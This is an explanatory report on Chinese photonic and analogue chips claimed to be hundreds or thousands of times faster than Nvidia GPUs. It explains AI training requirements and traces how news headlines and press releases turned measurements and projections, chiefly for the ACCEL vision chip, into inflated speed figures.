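# Chinese "faster than Nvidia" chip claims and usable AI compute

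## What frontier AI training needs and how the novel chips compute

Since 2023, news outlets have reported that experimental chips from Chinese laboratories run a hundred to several thousand times faster than processors from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which are digital processors originally developed for computer graphics. They account for about two thirds of all AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese chips include photonic chips, which do part of their computing with light; analogue memory chips, which use electric currents flowing through arrays of tiny resistors; and quantum processors, which use quantum states.

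The relevance of such a speed figure to AI depends on how closely the chip's task resembles training or running a large model. The useful measure is deployable AI compute, meaning hardware that a company can buy or build in quantity and that runs large AI models reliably, with memory, networking and software that work. Its most demanding use is frontier training, which means training the largest and most capable models on many thousands of processors working together. Inference, which means running a trained model, demands less of the hardware because the model no longer changes.

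### Matrix multiplication and the training step

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations using adjustable numbers, called weights, stored in large tables called matrices. To compute each output, a layer of the network multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products, using a different set of weights for each output. Inputs of 3 and 5 with weights of 2 and −1 give 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million such multiplications and nearly as many additions. A nonlinear function is then applied to the results, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a large model, so a device that can only multiply matrices is still worth building.

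Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the layers to produce predictions, and the hardware must keep every layer's intermediate results for the backward pass. The software then measures the error. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, calculating each weight's gradient, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer: one uses the layer's matrix with rows and columns swapped to carry the error back to the layer before, and the other combines the error with the stored intermediate results. In the weight update, the software moves each weight slightly against its gradient, in the simplest case by w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small number called the learning rate.

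For every token, or fragment of text, in the training data, each weight requires about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The usual estimate is therefore that training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of tokens. Inference takes only 2 × N per token. Training's other requirements account for more of the difference than the extra arithmetic does. The machine also has to store intermediate results, multiply by each matrix in both directions, rewrite all its weights at every step, and represent changes far smaller than the weights.

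### What a frontier run requires

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Repeating the Grok 4 run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, released in 2022, would take nearly five months if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

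Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has the capacity of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

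Chips reach their speed partly by computing with numbers stored in fewer bits. According to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits roughly doubles throughput, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. BF16, a 16-bit format, was the standard for years. Newer formats include FP8, which uses 8 bits, and NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia's newest chips use for training. However, short formats can round away the small weight updates through which a network learns. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Training software therefore usually multiplies in a short format and keeps a master copy of the weights in a longer one.

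That copy takes memory. A common training recipe stores about 16 bytes for each weight: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for two running averages that steady the updates. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so training needs at least 56 of them, whereas inference with one byte per weight would fit on four. The memory must also be fast, and Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU.

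Since no single chip can hold the model, the chips have to exchange data constantly, and after each step the copies of the model working on different examples must combine their gradients. For a trillion weights, the gradients take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with the 71 others in its rack at up to 3 terabytes per second, but with the network beyond the rack at only 0.45 terabytes per second, so one GPU would need several seconds to send the full set over that connection. Engineers divide the transfer among many links and overlap it with computation. Where this fails, the arithmetic units sit idle. Epoch AI points out in its study of Huawei's chips that this loss grows with the size of the cluster.

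Training has to run for weeks or months. If each of 100,000 processors failed once in ten years, one would fail about every 53 minutes, so the software regularly saves the state of the run and restarts from the last good copy. Nvidia's datasheet of June 2026 lists health checks that need no downtime and network parts that technicians can swap while the rack runs, but it gives no failure rates. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, so a slow chip cannot make up for its speed simply by running for years. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027.

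Training also needs software, which is easy to overlook because it has no figure on a datasheet. Programmers write a model in a high-level language, and layers of libraries turn it into instructions for thousands of chips, work out the backward pass and schedule traffic between the chips. Nvidia's version, CUDA, is mature. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less so, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Even conventional digital chips from companies with large engineering staffs have these problems, and a photonic chip starts with almost none of this software.

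### The reference processors

The following speeds are published peaks in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. They are "dense" figures, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that no figure was given.

| Processor | Release year | BF16 (TOPS) | FP8 (TOPS) | 4-bit (TOPS) | Power (watts) |
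|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | about 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | – |

The A100 and H100 figures are Nvidia's own for the server versions. The A100 handles 8-bit whole numbers instead of FP8, and Nvidia rates it at 624 TOPS for them. The B200's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds come from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud provider CUDO Compute, and its BF16 speed is half its 8-bit speed. The Rubin speeds are Nvidia's listed figures, and the 1,800 watts is the power per GPU that Nvidia assumes in its performance projections for a four-GPU version. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in December, in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, that Nvidia ships more than 1,000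 Rubin racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month.

The Ascend speeds are from Epoch AI, which rates the chip at about half an H100. The first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Power is easier to judge for a whole Huawei site than for this chip. The Horinger site, which runs on the older Ascend 910B and 910C, has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2,100 watts for each H100's worth of capacity.

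News reports and papers mostly compare the novel chips with the A100 or the H100, but a chip ten times as fast as the A100 in BF16 would still be slower than one Rubin GPU. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and the A100 is now six years old.

### Multiplying matrices with light and current

The photonic and analogue memory chips both represent numbers as physical quantities, such as the brightness of a light beam or the size of a voltage. They multiply and add these numbers as the quantities pass through the device.

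In a diffractive chip, the input numbers set the brightness or timing of the light waves at a row of points. The light passes through a mask, a thin layer that dims or delays it by a different amount at each point. Past the mask, the light from each point spreads out, or diffracts, and overlaps with light from the others, so each point on the next mask receives a weighted sum of the light leaving the previous one. After a few masks, detectors measure the brightness at the output positions. Designers find the mask patterns by training a simulated version of the chip on a digital computer before manufacturing the masks. Ozcan's group at UCLA introduced the method in 2018 and used it to recognise 91.75 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits, according to the review *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

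The review calls that classification "zero-energy", which is true of the masks but not of the light source or the detectors. The more serious limitation for training is that a manufactured mask cannot change, so its weights cannot be updated. Researchers have built programmable versions from components like those in a video projector, but these are larger and slower. Size is a problem for both kinds, because the masks need as many adjustable points as the number of inputs times the number of outputs to reproduce an arbitrary matrix. Han and colleagues credit this result to Kulce's group. The 4,096-by-4,096 layer above would need 16.8 million points.

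Interference chips guide light through waveguides, which are narrow channels on the chip's surface. Their basic element, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam between two paths, delays one of them and rejoins them. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves half a wavelength apart cancel. If φ is the delay expressed as an angle, one exit receives a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light and the other receives the rest. For example, a delay of 60 degrees sends 75 per cent of the light to one exit and 25 per cent to the other. The delay therefore acts as a weight, which a small heater or a voltage can change. A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can perform any operation on N beams that conserves their total energy, and two such meshes with a row of attenuators or amplifiers between them can implement any matrix.

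These chips are programmable but bulky. In 2017, Shen's group used 56 interferometers to multiply 4-by-4 matrices. Han and colleagues report that the chip recognised spoken vowels with 76.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.7 per cent for a digital computer. A single mesh for 4,096 beams would need about 8.4 million interferometers. Designers can instead split a large matrix into small blocks and load them one after another, but every reload requires fetching weights from memory, which optical computing was supposed to avoid.

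The analogue memory chip computes with electricity rather than light. Its memory devices, also known as memristors, sit at the crossings of a grid of wires, and each stores a weight as its conductance (the inverse of resistance). The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals the voltage times the conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from all the devices in a column add together in a shared wire. For example, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts across conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens produce currents of 1 and 4 microamperes, for a total of 5. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually represent a weight by the difference between two devices. Applying voltages to the columns and reading currents from the rows multiplies by the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which the backward pass needs.

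All three can be fast because they compute every product in the matrix at the same time, and light crosses a centimetre of silicon waveguide in roughly a tenth of a nanosecond. They can also use little energy because the weights stay in place, while a digital chip spends much of its energy moving numbers between memory and arithmetic units. The advantage grows with size, because an array with N inputs and N outputs does N² multiplications in one pass but has only 2N signals going in and out. Those signals have to be converted between digital and analogue form, and the converters can use more energy than the array.

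Analogue chips are more vulnerable to noise than digital ones. A digital circuit distinguishes only between 0 and 1 and cleans up the signal at every stage, which removes small disturbances, while an analogue device passes them on. In photonic chips, a detector that counts n photons on average has an uncertainty of about √n. Keeping that error down to one part in 256, the step size of an 8-bit number, takes about 65,000 photons, and each further bit of precision takes four times as much light. Losing light makes this worse. In a model by Shafiee's group that Han and colleagues cite, a small interferometer network with 16 inputs could lose 38 decibels, leaving about one part in 6,000 of the light, and classification accuracy collapsed. Stray light from one channel also leaks into its neighbours, and heat from one delay element disturbs the next. In resistance arrays, the stored resistances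 drift and vary from device to device, the wires add resistance, and the current fluctuates. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) explains that finer converters help in photonic systems but use more power.

### How to read a speed figure

Latency is the time from one input to its result, and throughput is the amount of work finished per second. A chip can have lower latency than another and still have lower throughput. Suppose an optical chip classifies images one at a time, taking a microsecond for each, while a GPU takes a millisecond but processes 10,000 images together. The optical chip's latency is a thousand times lower, but the GPU classifies ten times as many images per second.

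A GPU's performance in such a test depends on batch size, the number of inputs processed at once. With a batch of one, a large network and one byte per weight, a Rubin GPU performs only two operations for each weight it reads from memory. Memory bandwidth then limits it to about 38 TOPS, or 0.2 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Keeping its arithmetic units busy would take a batch of around 450. A very small network also leaves most of the chip idle, because there is too little work to occupy it. Training uses large batches, so a comparison with a GPU at batch size one is a poor guide to training performance.

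Precision is how finely a chip distinguishes numerical values, usually given in bits. Four bits can represent 16 levels and eight bits 256. Classifying images correctly with 4-bit values therefore does not show that a chip matches a GPU working in BF16, a 16-bit format, even if both perform the same number of operations per second.

The system boundary is the set of parts whose time and energy a measurement includes. Han and colleagues describe a photonic processor from 2025 that performs 65.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Its efficiency is 41 TOPS per watt when only the optical power is counted, but including the electrical power lowers it to about 0.8, close to that of an A100 in BF16. The boundary also affects figures for GPUs. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU, compared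 with 1,800 watts for the GPU alone.

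## What the news reports claimed

Five reports in the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, cover most of the claims. *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster* (Zhang, 2023) describes ACCEL, a Tsinghua University chip that recognises images using light and analogue electronics. *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (Bela, October 2025) describes an analogue memory chip from Peking University that solves systems of equations. *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster* (Zhang, December 2025) describes LightGen, an optical chip that generates images.

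The other two reports appeared in July 2026. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) covered another Peking University chip, which uses phase-change memory, a type of analogue memory, to model the folded surface of the brain. Nine days later, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reported on a Peking University system that connects chips with light.

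The table also includes both versions of a headline from the technology website Tom's Hardware, *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023), and one from the science news site Live Science, *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip*. Each age is the time from the comparison chip's release to the headline's publication.

| Date | Report | Device | Headline factor | Comparison chip and age | Journal | Origin of the factor |
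|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Zhang | ACCEL | 3,000 | A100, 3 years | Nature | Paper: two measured times |
| 4 Nov 2023 | Tom's Hardware, first version | ACCEL | 3,000 | A100, 3 years | Nature | Paper, but with a faulty explanation by the reporter |
| 5 Nov 2023 | Tom's Hardware, corrected | ACCEL | 3.7 | A100, 3 years | Nature | Reporter's own division |
| Oct 2025 | Bela | Analogue solver | 1,000 ("could") | H100, 3 years | Nature Electronics | Paper: projection |
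| Late 2025 | Live Science | Analogue solver | 1,000 ("is") | H100, 3 years | Nature Electronics | Paper: projection |
| Dec 2025 | Zhang | LightGen | 100 | A100, 5 years | Science | Paper |
| Jul 2026 | Chik | Phase-change chip | up to 478 | A100, 6 years | Science | Paper: measurements and simulations |
| Jul 2026 | Zhang | Optical links between chips | 100 | None named | National Science Review | Press reports of the paper |

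### How ACCEL became both 3,000 and 3.7 times faster

The figure of 3,000 comes from a timed test in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023), in which ACCEL and an A100 sorted photographs into three categories. ACCEL took 72 nanoseconds per image and the A100 took 0.26 milliseconds, about 3,600 times as long, so the headline figure is rounded down. Measured energy use was 4.38 nanojoules per image for ACCEL and 18.5 millijoules for the A100, a ratio of about 4.2 million, which SCMP reported as 4 million. The chips processed the images one at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle.

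Chen and colleagues give a far smaller ratio in the abstract of the same paper. They put ACCEL's computing speed at 4,600 trillion operations per second (TOPS), which they say is roughly ten times that of the best existing processors.

SCMP treated the two results as one. Zhang wrote that ACCEL had reached 4.6 PFLOPS (4,600 trillion floating-point operations per second) and that this was 3,000 times faster than an A100. If so, the A100 would reach only about 1.5 trillion operations per second, but its BF16 peak is 312 trillion.

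Tom's Hardware made a similar mistake and then tried to correct it. *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3000X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023), on the news aggregator Best of AI, preserves the original headline, dated 4 November. According to a reader's comment under the article, the reporter had compared 4.6 trillion operations per second for ACCEL with 0.312 quadrillion for the A100. The A100 would be 68 times faster by those numbers. Even with its speed corrected to 4.6 quadrillion, ACCEL would be only 15 times faster than the A100.

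The next day Tom's Hardware added a note about miscalculations and changed the figure in its headline to 3.7. That is 4,600 TOPS divided by 1,248 TOPS, the highest 8-bit speed on the A100's datasheet. Nvidia marks that speed "with sparsity", meaning it includes the speedup from skipping zeros. Without that speedup, the A100's 8-bit peak is 624 TOPS, and the ratio is 7.4.

The ratio compares throughputs whether the divisor is 624 or 1,248, and the A100's throughput is a theoretical maximum, not a measurement on images. The corrected headline nevertheless presents 3.7 as the advantage "in Computer Vision Tasks". In the one vision task on which the researchers timed both chips, ACCEL was 3,600 times as fast. The corrected article also calls ACCEL "simulated", although the team had built and tested it, and says it processes about 13,000 frames per second. At 72 nanoseconds per frame, the rate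 is nearly 14 million frames per second.

Neither ratio is a reliable guide to how the two chips would compare on other AI work. The 3,600 figure comes from a small task poorly suited to the GPU, and the 3.7 figure depends on what Chen's group counted as an operation.

Tsinghua University's own account also confuses response time with computing speed. In *Nature | All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, a web page dated May 2024, its automation department wrote that the chip beat high-performance GPUs by over three thousand times "in computing speed". The paper uses that term for operations per second, and claims the chip is about ten times faster by that measure.

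SCMP quoted Tsinghua as stating that the energy existing chips use in an hour could power ACCEL for over 500 years. The paper's measurements imply an average power of about 71 watts for the A100 and 0.06 watts for ACCEL, so an hour of the GPU's energy would run ACCEL for about 49 days. To run for even 480 years, ACCEL would have to process images as slowly as the GPU and use no energy between images.

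### Where the qualifiers disappear

SCMP's headline claims only that ACCEL performs an "AI task" 3,000 times faster. The line beneath it adds that the chip is limited to selected tasks, and in the second paragraph Zhang notes that it cannot immediately replace the chips in computers or smartphones. Tsinghua University's *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster* reproduces the full text, where the clearest statement of the chip's limits comes in the fourteenth paragraph. That paragraph says the analogue design restricts the chip to specific problems and that it cannot run varied programs.

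Some later headlines omitted the task to which the speed claim was limited. Electronic Specifier's headline was *China develop AI chip that’s 3,000 times faster than Nvidia’s A100*, though the article's first sentence names the task. Zuhair, in *Chinese Research Paper For “ACCEL” Analog AI Chip Claims 3000x Speedup*, also wrote that the chip beat the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, although the timed test used an A100. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese scientists develop super-efficient all-analog photoelectronic chip* names the task, image classification, but replaces the A100 with an unnamed "top-of-the-line GPU".

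In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their analogue solver with a single core of each GPU. Their abstract omits this qualifier, the most important one, and refers only to "state-of-the-art digital processors". An H100 has nearly 17,000 cores, and the paper treats GPU throughput as proportional to the number of cores, so a thousand times the throughput of one core is a small fraction of the whole chip's. The largest matrix they inverted in an experiment had 16 rows and 16 columns. Their performance curves are labelled "Projected", and they expect a thousandfold advantage only "in the best case", which requires larger arrays and faster circuits than they had built. The abstract signals these limits only with the word "could".

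Bela's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (Peking University, 2025) has "could" in the headline and "With future improvements" in the second paragraph, which states the condition more explicitly than the abstract does. But the full text ends with the team's statement that the device had already surpassed top-tier GPUs on medium-sized equations. In the paper, that result is a projection for 32-by-32 matrices, again compared with single cores.

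China's *Science and Technology Daily* dropped the qualifier partway through a sentence. 张 (2025), in *首次!突破世纪难题!我国成功研制出新型芯片*, wrote that the chip beats the single-core performance of a high-end GPU on 32-by-32 matrices. For 128-by-128 matrices, the same sentence says the chip has more than 1,000 times the throughput of "top digital processors" and does a GPU's daily work in a minute. Live Science then reported the projection as something that had already happened. Its headline says the chip "is" 1,000 times faster, although the line below it says "may be capable". The article says that the researchers made adjustments and the device "then trounced" the GPUs.

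SCMP reported the phase-change chip's results more carefully than Peking University did. The abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 478 times the speed of an A100, obtained "through hardware measurements and simulations". SCMP's headline has "up to 478", and Chik gives the whole range in the text. Two weeks later, Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) gave only the upper figure and left out the simulations. Its title also compared the chip with the human brain, which the abstract does not do. Ten days before that release, Elmarhar (2026) had ended the headline of *A New AI Chip Is Reportedly 478× Faster Than an NVIDIA GPU* with the warning "But There's a Catch".

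The last headline in the table misidentifies the invention. According to the line below it, Zhang's "optical chip" is an optical interconnect for standard electronic chips. Łysoń (2026), in *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy. Chiny połączyły chipy światłem*, explains that FPGAs, electronic chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, still do the computing, while light carries data between them. That could matter for AI training, where slow connections leave processors idle, but it does not make a processor compute a hundred times faster.

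### The A100 as "market leader"

In its LightGen headline, SCMP calls the comparison chip "Nvidia's market leader". The chip was an A100, as Notebookcheck reported. Nvidia's datasheet for A100 systems dates from August 2020, and the company had released the H100 and the B200 by December 2025. The Star republished the story in Malaysia with the headline unchanged (*Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster*, 2025).

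A B200 has about eight times the A100's peak speed in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. If a GPU's time on LightGen's tasks fell in proportion to its peak speed, the factor of 100 would shrink to about 12. It would shrink less for networks too small to use a GPU's full capacity.

The research papers had already described the hardware they used for comparison as "state-of-the-art" before the newspaper did. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) claims more than a hundredfold advantage over "state-of-the-art electronic chips". Chik reports that the team behind the phase-change chip compared it with "state-of-the-art" A100 systems, but the paper's abstract uses the phrase for specialised hardware that does the same kind of calculation. The new chip was only 4 to 36 times faster than that hardware. No headline in the table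 uses this smaller range, although it compares the chip with its closest competitors.

The A100 is no longer current, but a university group in China may have no newer GPU to test because US export controls restrict sales of advanced Nvidia chips there. The analogue solver's benchmark also included an even older GPU, AMD's Vega 20 from 2018, which Live Science called a major player in AI training alongside the H100.

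### Where the exaggeration enters

The factors reported for ACCEL, the analogue solver, LightGen and the phase-change chip all come from the papers, contrary to the common explanation that journalists invent the numbers in such headlines. The one factor that a reporter clearly calculated, Tom's Hardware's 3.7, is also the smallest. SCMP's headline on LightGen used the measured hundredfold gain, although Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025) mentions a theoretical gain of seven orders of magnitude with better input devices.

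Research on health news also finds that much exaggeration starts before a story reaches a journalist. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. The study was observational, so it could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

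Two later studies tested whether more careful releases help. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner's group added 534 releases from journals and found that caveats in a release made caveats in the news much more likely, without reducing coverage. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 releases from nine press offices. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers had proposed wording closer to the evidence, against 52 per cent otherwise. Press offices did not always adopt the proposals. The gap was wider, 60 against 32 per cent, when releases were sorted by the wording they actually contained, but that comparison was not randomised.

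The chip stories fit this pattern only in part. Peking University's release on the phase-change chip was less careful than SCMP's report, and the 500-year figure came from Tsinghua itself. But Live Science changed "could" to "is", though nothing in the abstract supported the change, and SCMP added the phrase "market leader". Eight headlines, most about striking results, are too few to show how often each party is responsible.

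Another limit of applying the health studies to chips is that they measure a news report's accuracy against the paper it covers. By that standard, SCMP's ACCEL headline doesn't exaggerate, since it names a task, a comparison chip and a factor slightly below the measured one. Its weakness is the researchers' choice of comparison, which could mislead readers about the chip's use for AI even if a journalist repeated it accurately.

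## A timed test against a GPU: the ACCEL vision chip

The "3,000 times faster" headlines come from a timed test in which Chen and colleagues had ACCEL and the A100 do the same task at the same accuracy, which makes it a good starting point for judging the chips themselves. How much the result matters for AI compute depends on what ACCEL can do and why the A100 took so long.

### How ACCEL recognises an image

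An ordinary vision system photographs a scene, converts each pixel's brightness into a digital number and sends the numbers to a processor. ACCEL replaces the camera's sensor and processes the light directly. The light passes through two glass masks and lands on a small electronic chip, which adds up the currents the light produces.

Each mask has 400 × 400 points, and the depth of the glass at each point sets one of eight delays. Together the masks condense a 256 × 256-pixel image into a pattern that 1,024 detectors can pick up.

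The detectors are photodiodes, which turn light into current, in a 32 × 32 grid. They respond to brightness, which is proportional to the square of the light wave's amplitude, and this gives the network a nonlinear step that the glass cannot provide. A memory cell beside each photodiode holds a weight of +1 or −1, which determines which of two shared wires the current flows to. The difference between the voltage drops on the two wires is the output:

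ΔV ∝ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

Here x is the brightness at a photodiode and w is that photodiode's weight. If there were only three photodiodes, with brightnesses of 5, 3 and 2 and weights of +1, −1 and +1, the result would be 5 − 3 + 2 = 4.

The chip computes one such sum for each category, switching to a new set of weights each time, and a comparator picks the largest. Three categories need 1,024 × 3 weights. The memory holds 16 sets, so the chip can distinguish at most 16 categories on its own.

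The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the electronic part on a 180-nanometre process, which dates from around 2000, whereas the A100 is a 7-nanometre chip. The electronic part measures 2.3 by 2.0 millimetres, but the light needs distance to spread out, so in the test device the masks stood 14 centimetres apart and the second mask was 14.5 centimetres in front of the photodiodes.

As is usual for diffractive chips, the researchers trained ACCEL's weights in a computer simulation before making the masks. To correct for manufacturing flaws and misalignment, they recorded the light reaching the photodiodes and retrained the binary weights on a computer. Their code page, *ACCEL*, says they tested this retraining code on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

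### Tasks and accuracy

Chen's group tested ACCEL on five tasks, in some cases adding a small digital layer that processed the chip's outputs.

| Task | Categories | Accuracy, all-analogue | Accuracy with a small digital layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| Cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 10 | 67.6% | 74.6% |
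| Photographs (part of ImageNet) | 3 | 82.0% | – |
| Direction of a moving vehicle | 5 | – | 92.6% |

The 85.5 per cent for Fashion-MNIST in the paper's abstract is the figure with the digital layer. That version also needs one 10-bit converter between the analogue chip and the digital layer, far fewer than a conventional sensor would use. For the three ten-category tasks, the researchers replaced the glass with a programmable liquid-crystal mask and used the first 1,000 test images of each set.

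The timed comparison used ImageNet photographs from three categories (horses, ambulances and wardrobes), so guessing would be right a third of the time. The standard ImageNet contest has 1,000 categories. ACCEL scored 82.0 per cent. On the same photographs, a digital network with three fully connected layers scored 75.3 per cent, and LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that slides filters across an image, scored 85.3 per cent. ACCEL's score is respectable for such simple hardware, but the task is very easy by current standards.

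### What the measured time and energy include

ACCEL needs 24 nanoseconds for each category's sum. Resetting the wires takes up to 12.5 nanoseconds, and the circuit's response takes 7.8. The chip then collects current until the output stands out from the noise, which takes at most 2.1 nanoseconds in bright light. These steps total 22.4 nanoseconds, which fits within 12 ticks of the chip's 2-nanosecond clock. Three sums take 72 nanoseconds and ten take 240, so recognition slows as the number of categories grows. It also slows in dim light, because collecting the current at 80 microwatts takes 9.2 nanoseconds instead of 2.1.

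The researchers measured these stages separately and added them up. The total leaves out the time needed to display the test image, which a liquid-crystal device wrote onto a laser beam. That is fair for ACCEL's intended use, where the light comes directly from a real scene, but it would not be fair in a data centre, where images are stored as numbers and would have to be displayed first. Liquid-crystal devices typically take milliseconds to change, which is longer than the A100's entire calculation.

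ACCEL uses 4.38 nanojoules per image: 3.4 for the laser, 0.6 for the control circuit, 0.4 for the memory and only about 0.01 for the analogue arithmetic in the electronic chip. Chen and colleagues describe the laser's share as the energy of the light, but a laser draws more electricity than it emits as light. They also don't list the display or the computer that runs the experiment. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026), a review of computing with waves, marks the energy boundary of the complete ACCEL system as unverified.

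ACCEL's 3,600-fold advantage in time and 4.2-million-fold advantage in energy come from these figures. The A100 averaged about 71 watts during the test, 18 per cent of its rated 400 watts, which suggests that most of the GPU was idle.

### How fast the A100 could have been

A figure from Chen and colleagues shows how little of the A100's capacity the test used. Their "LeNet-equivalent operation number" is the number of operations a LeNet network needs to match ACCEL's accuracy on a task. For 82.0 per cent accuracy on the three ImageNet categories, it is about 22 million. An A100 that performs 22 million operations in 0.26 milliseconds is running at 0.08 TOPS, or about 0.03 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 312 TOPS.

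At its full peak, the A100 would need

2.17 × 10⁷ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 70 nanoseconds

per image, which is almost exactly ACCEL's time. The A100 could approach that peak only with large batches. To see their effect, suppose that it spends a fixed 0.26 milliseconds starting each batch and then 70 nanoseconds on each image.

| Images in the batch | A100, wait for results | A100, average per image | ACCEL, time for the same images | A100 time ÷ ACCEL time |
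|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 ms | 260 µs | 0.072 µs | 3,600 |
| 100 | 0.27 ms | 2.7 µs | 7.2 µs | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 ms | 0.33 µs | 72 µs | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 ms | 0.096 µs | 720 µs | 1.3 |

ACCEL's throughput advantage falls from 3,600-fold to almost nothing, but its latency advantage remains because the A100 still needs at least 0.26 milliseconds to respond to a single image.

The table shows a best case for the GPU, because small networks like LeNet rarely use the A100's matrix units well enough to approach 312 TOPS. Transferring the images also takes time. At one byte per pixel, each image is about 65,500 bytes and takes 2 microseconds to reach the A100 over its standard connection to a computer, which runs at 32 gigabytes per second. For images arriving that way, ACCEL would still have about 28 times the A100's throughput.

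Chen and colleagues also ran the A100 with larger batches and plotted the results as dashed lines beside the one-at-a-time measurements. They quote no values from these runs in the main text, where every ratio comes from processing images one at a time.

A more recent measurement suggests that batching makes a large difference. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs* (2026) reports GPU results for a small digit-recognition network that work out to about 0.25 microseconds per image. Starting a program on a GPU takes longer than that, so the figure is almost certainly an average over many images. It is about a thousand times shorter than the A100's 0.26 milliseconds, though the digits are much smaller than the ImageNet photographs.

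Batching reduces ACCEL's headline energy advantage from millions of times to somewhere between hundreds and thousands, which is still a large gain, especially for a chip made on such an old process. An A100 drawing its full 400 watts for 70 nanoseconds per image would use 28 microjoules, more than 6,000 times as much as ACCEL. If the laser turned only a tenth of its electricity into light, the ratio would still be about 800.

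### Why one device has two speeds

Chen and colleagues rate ACCEL at about 4,550 TOPS and also at 301 TOPS. Both ratings use the same time, 72 nanoseconds, but they differ by a factor of 15 because they count the operations for one image differently.

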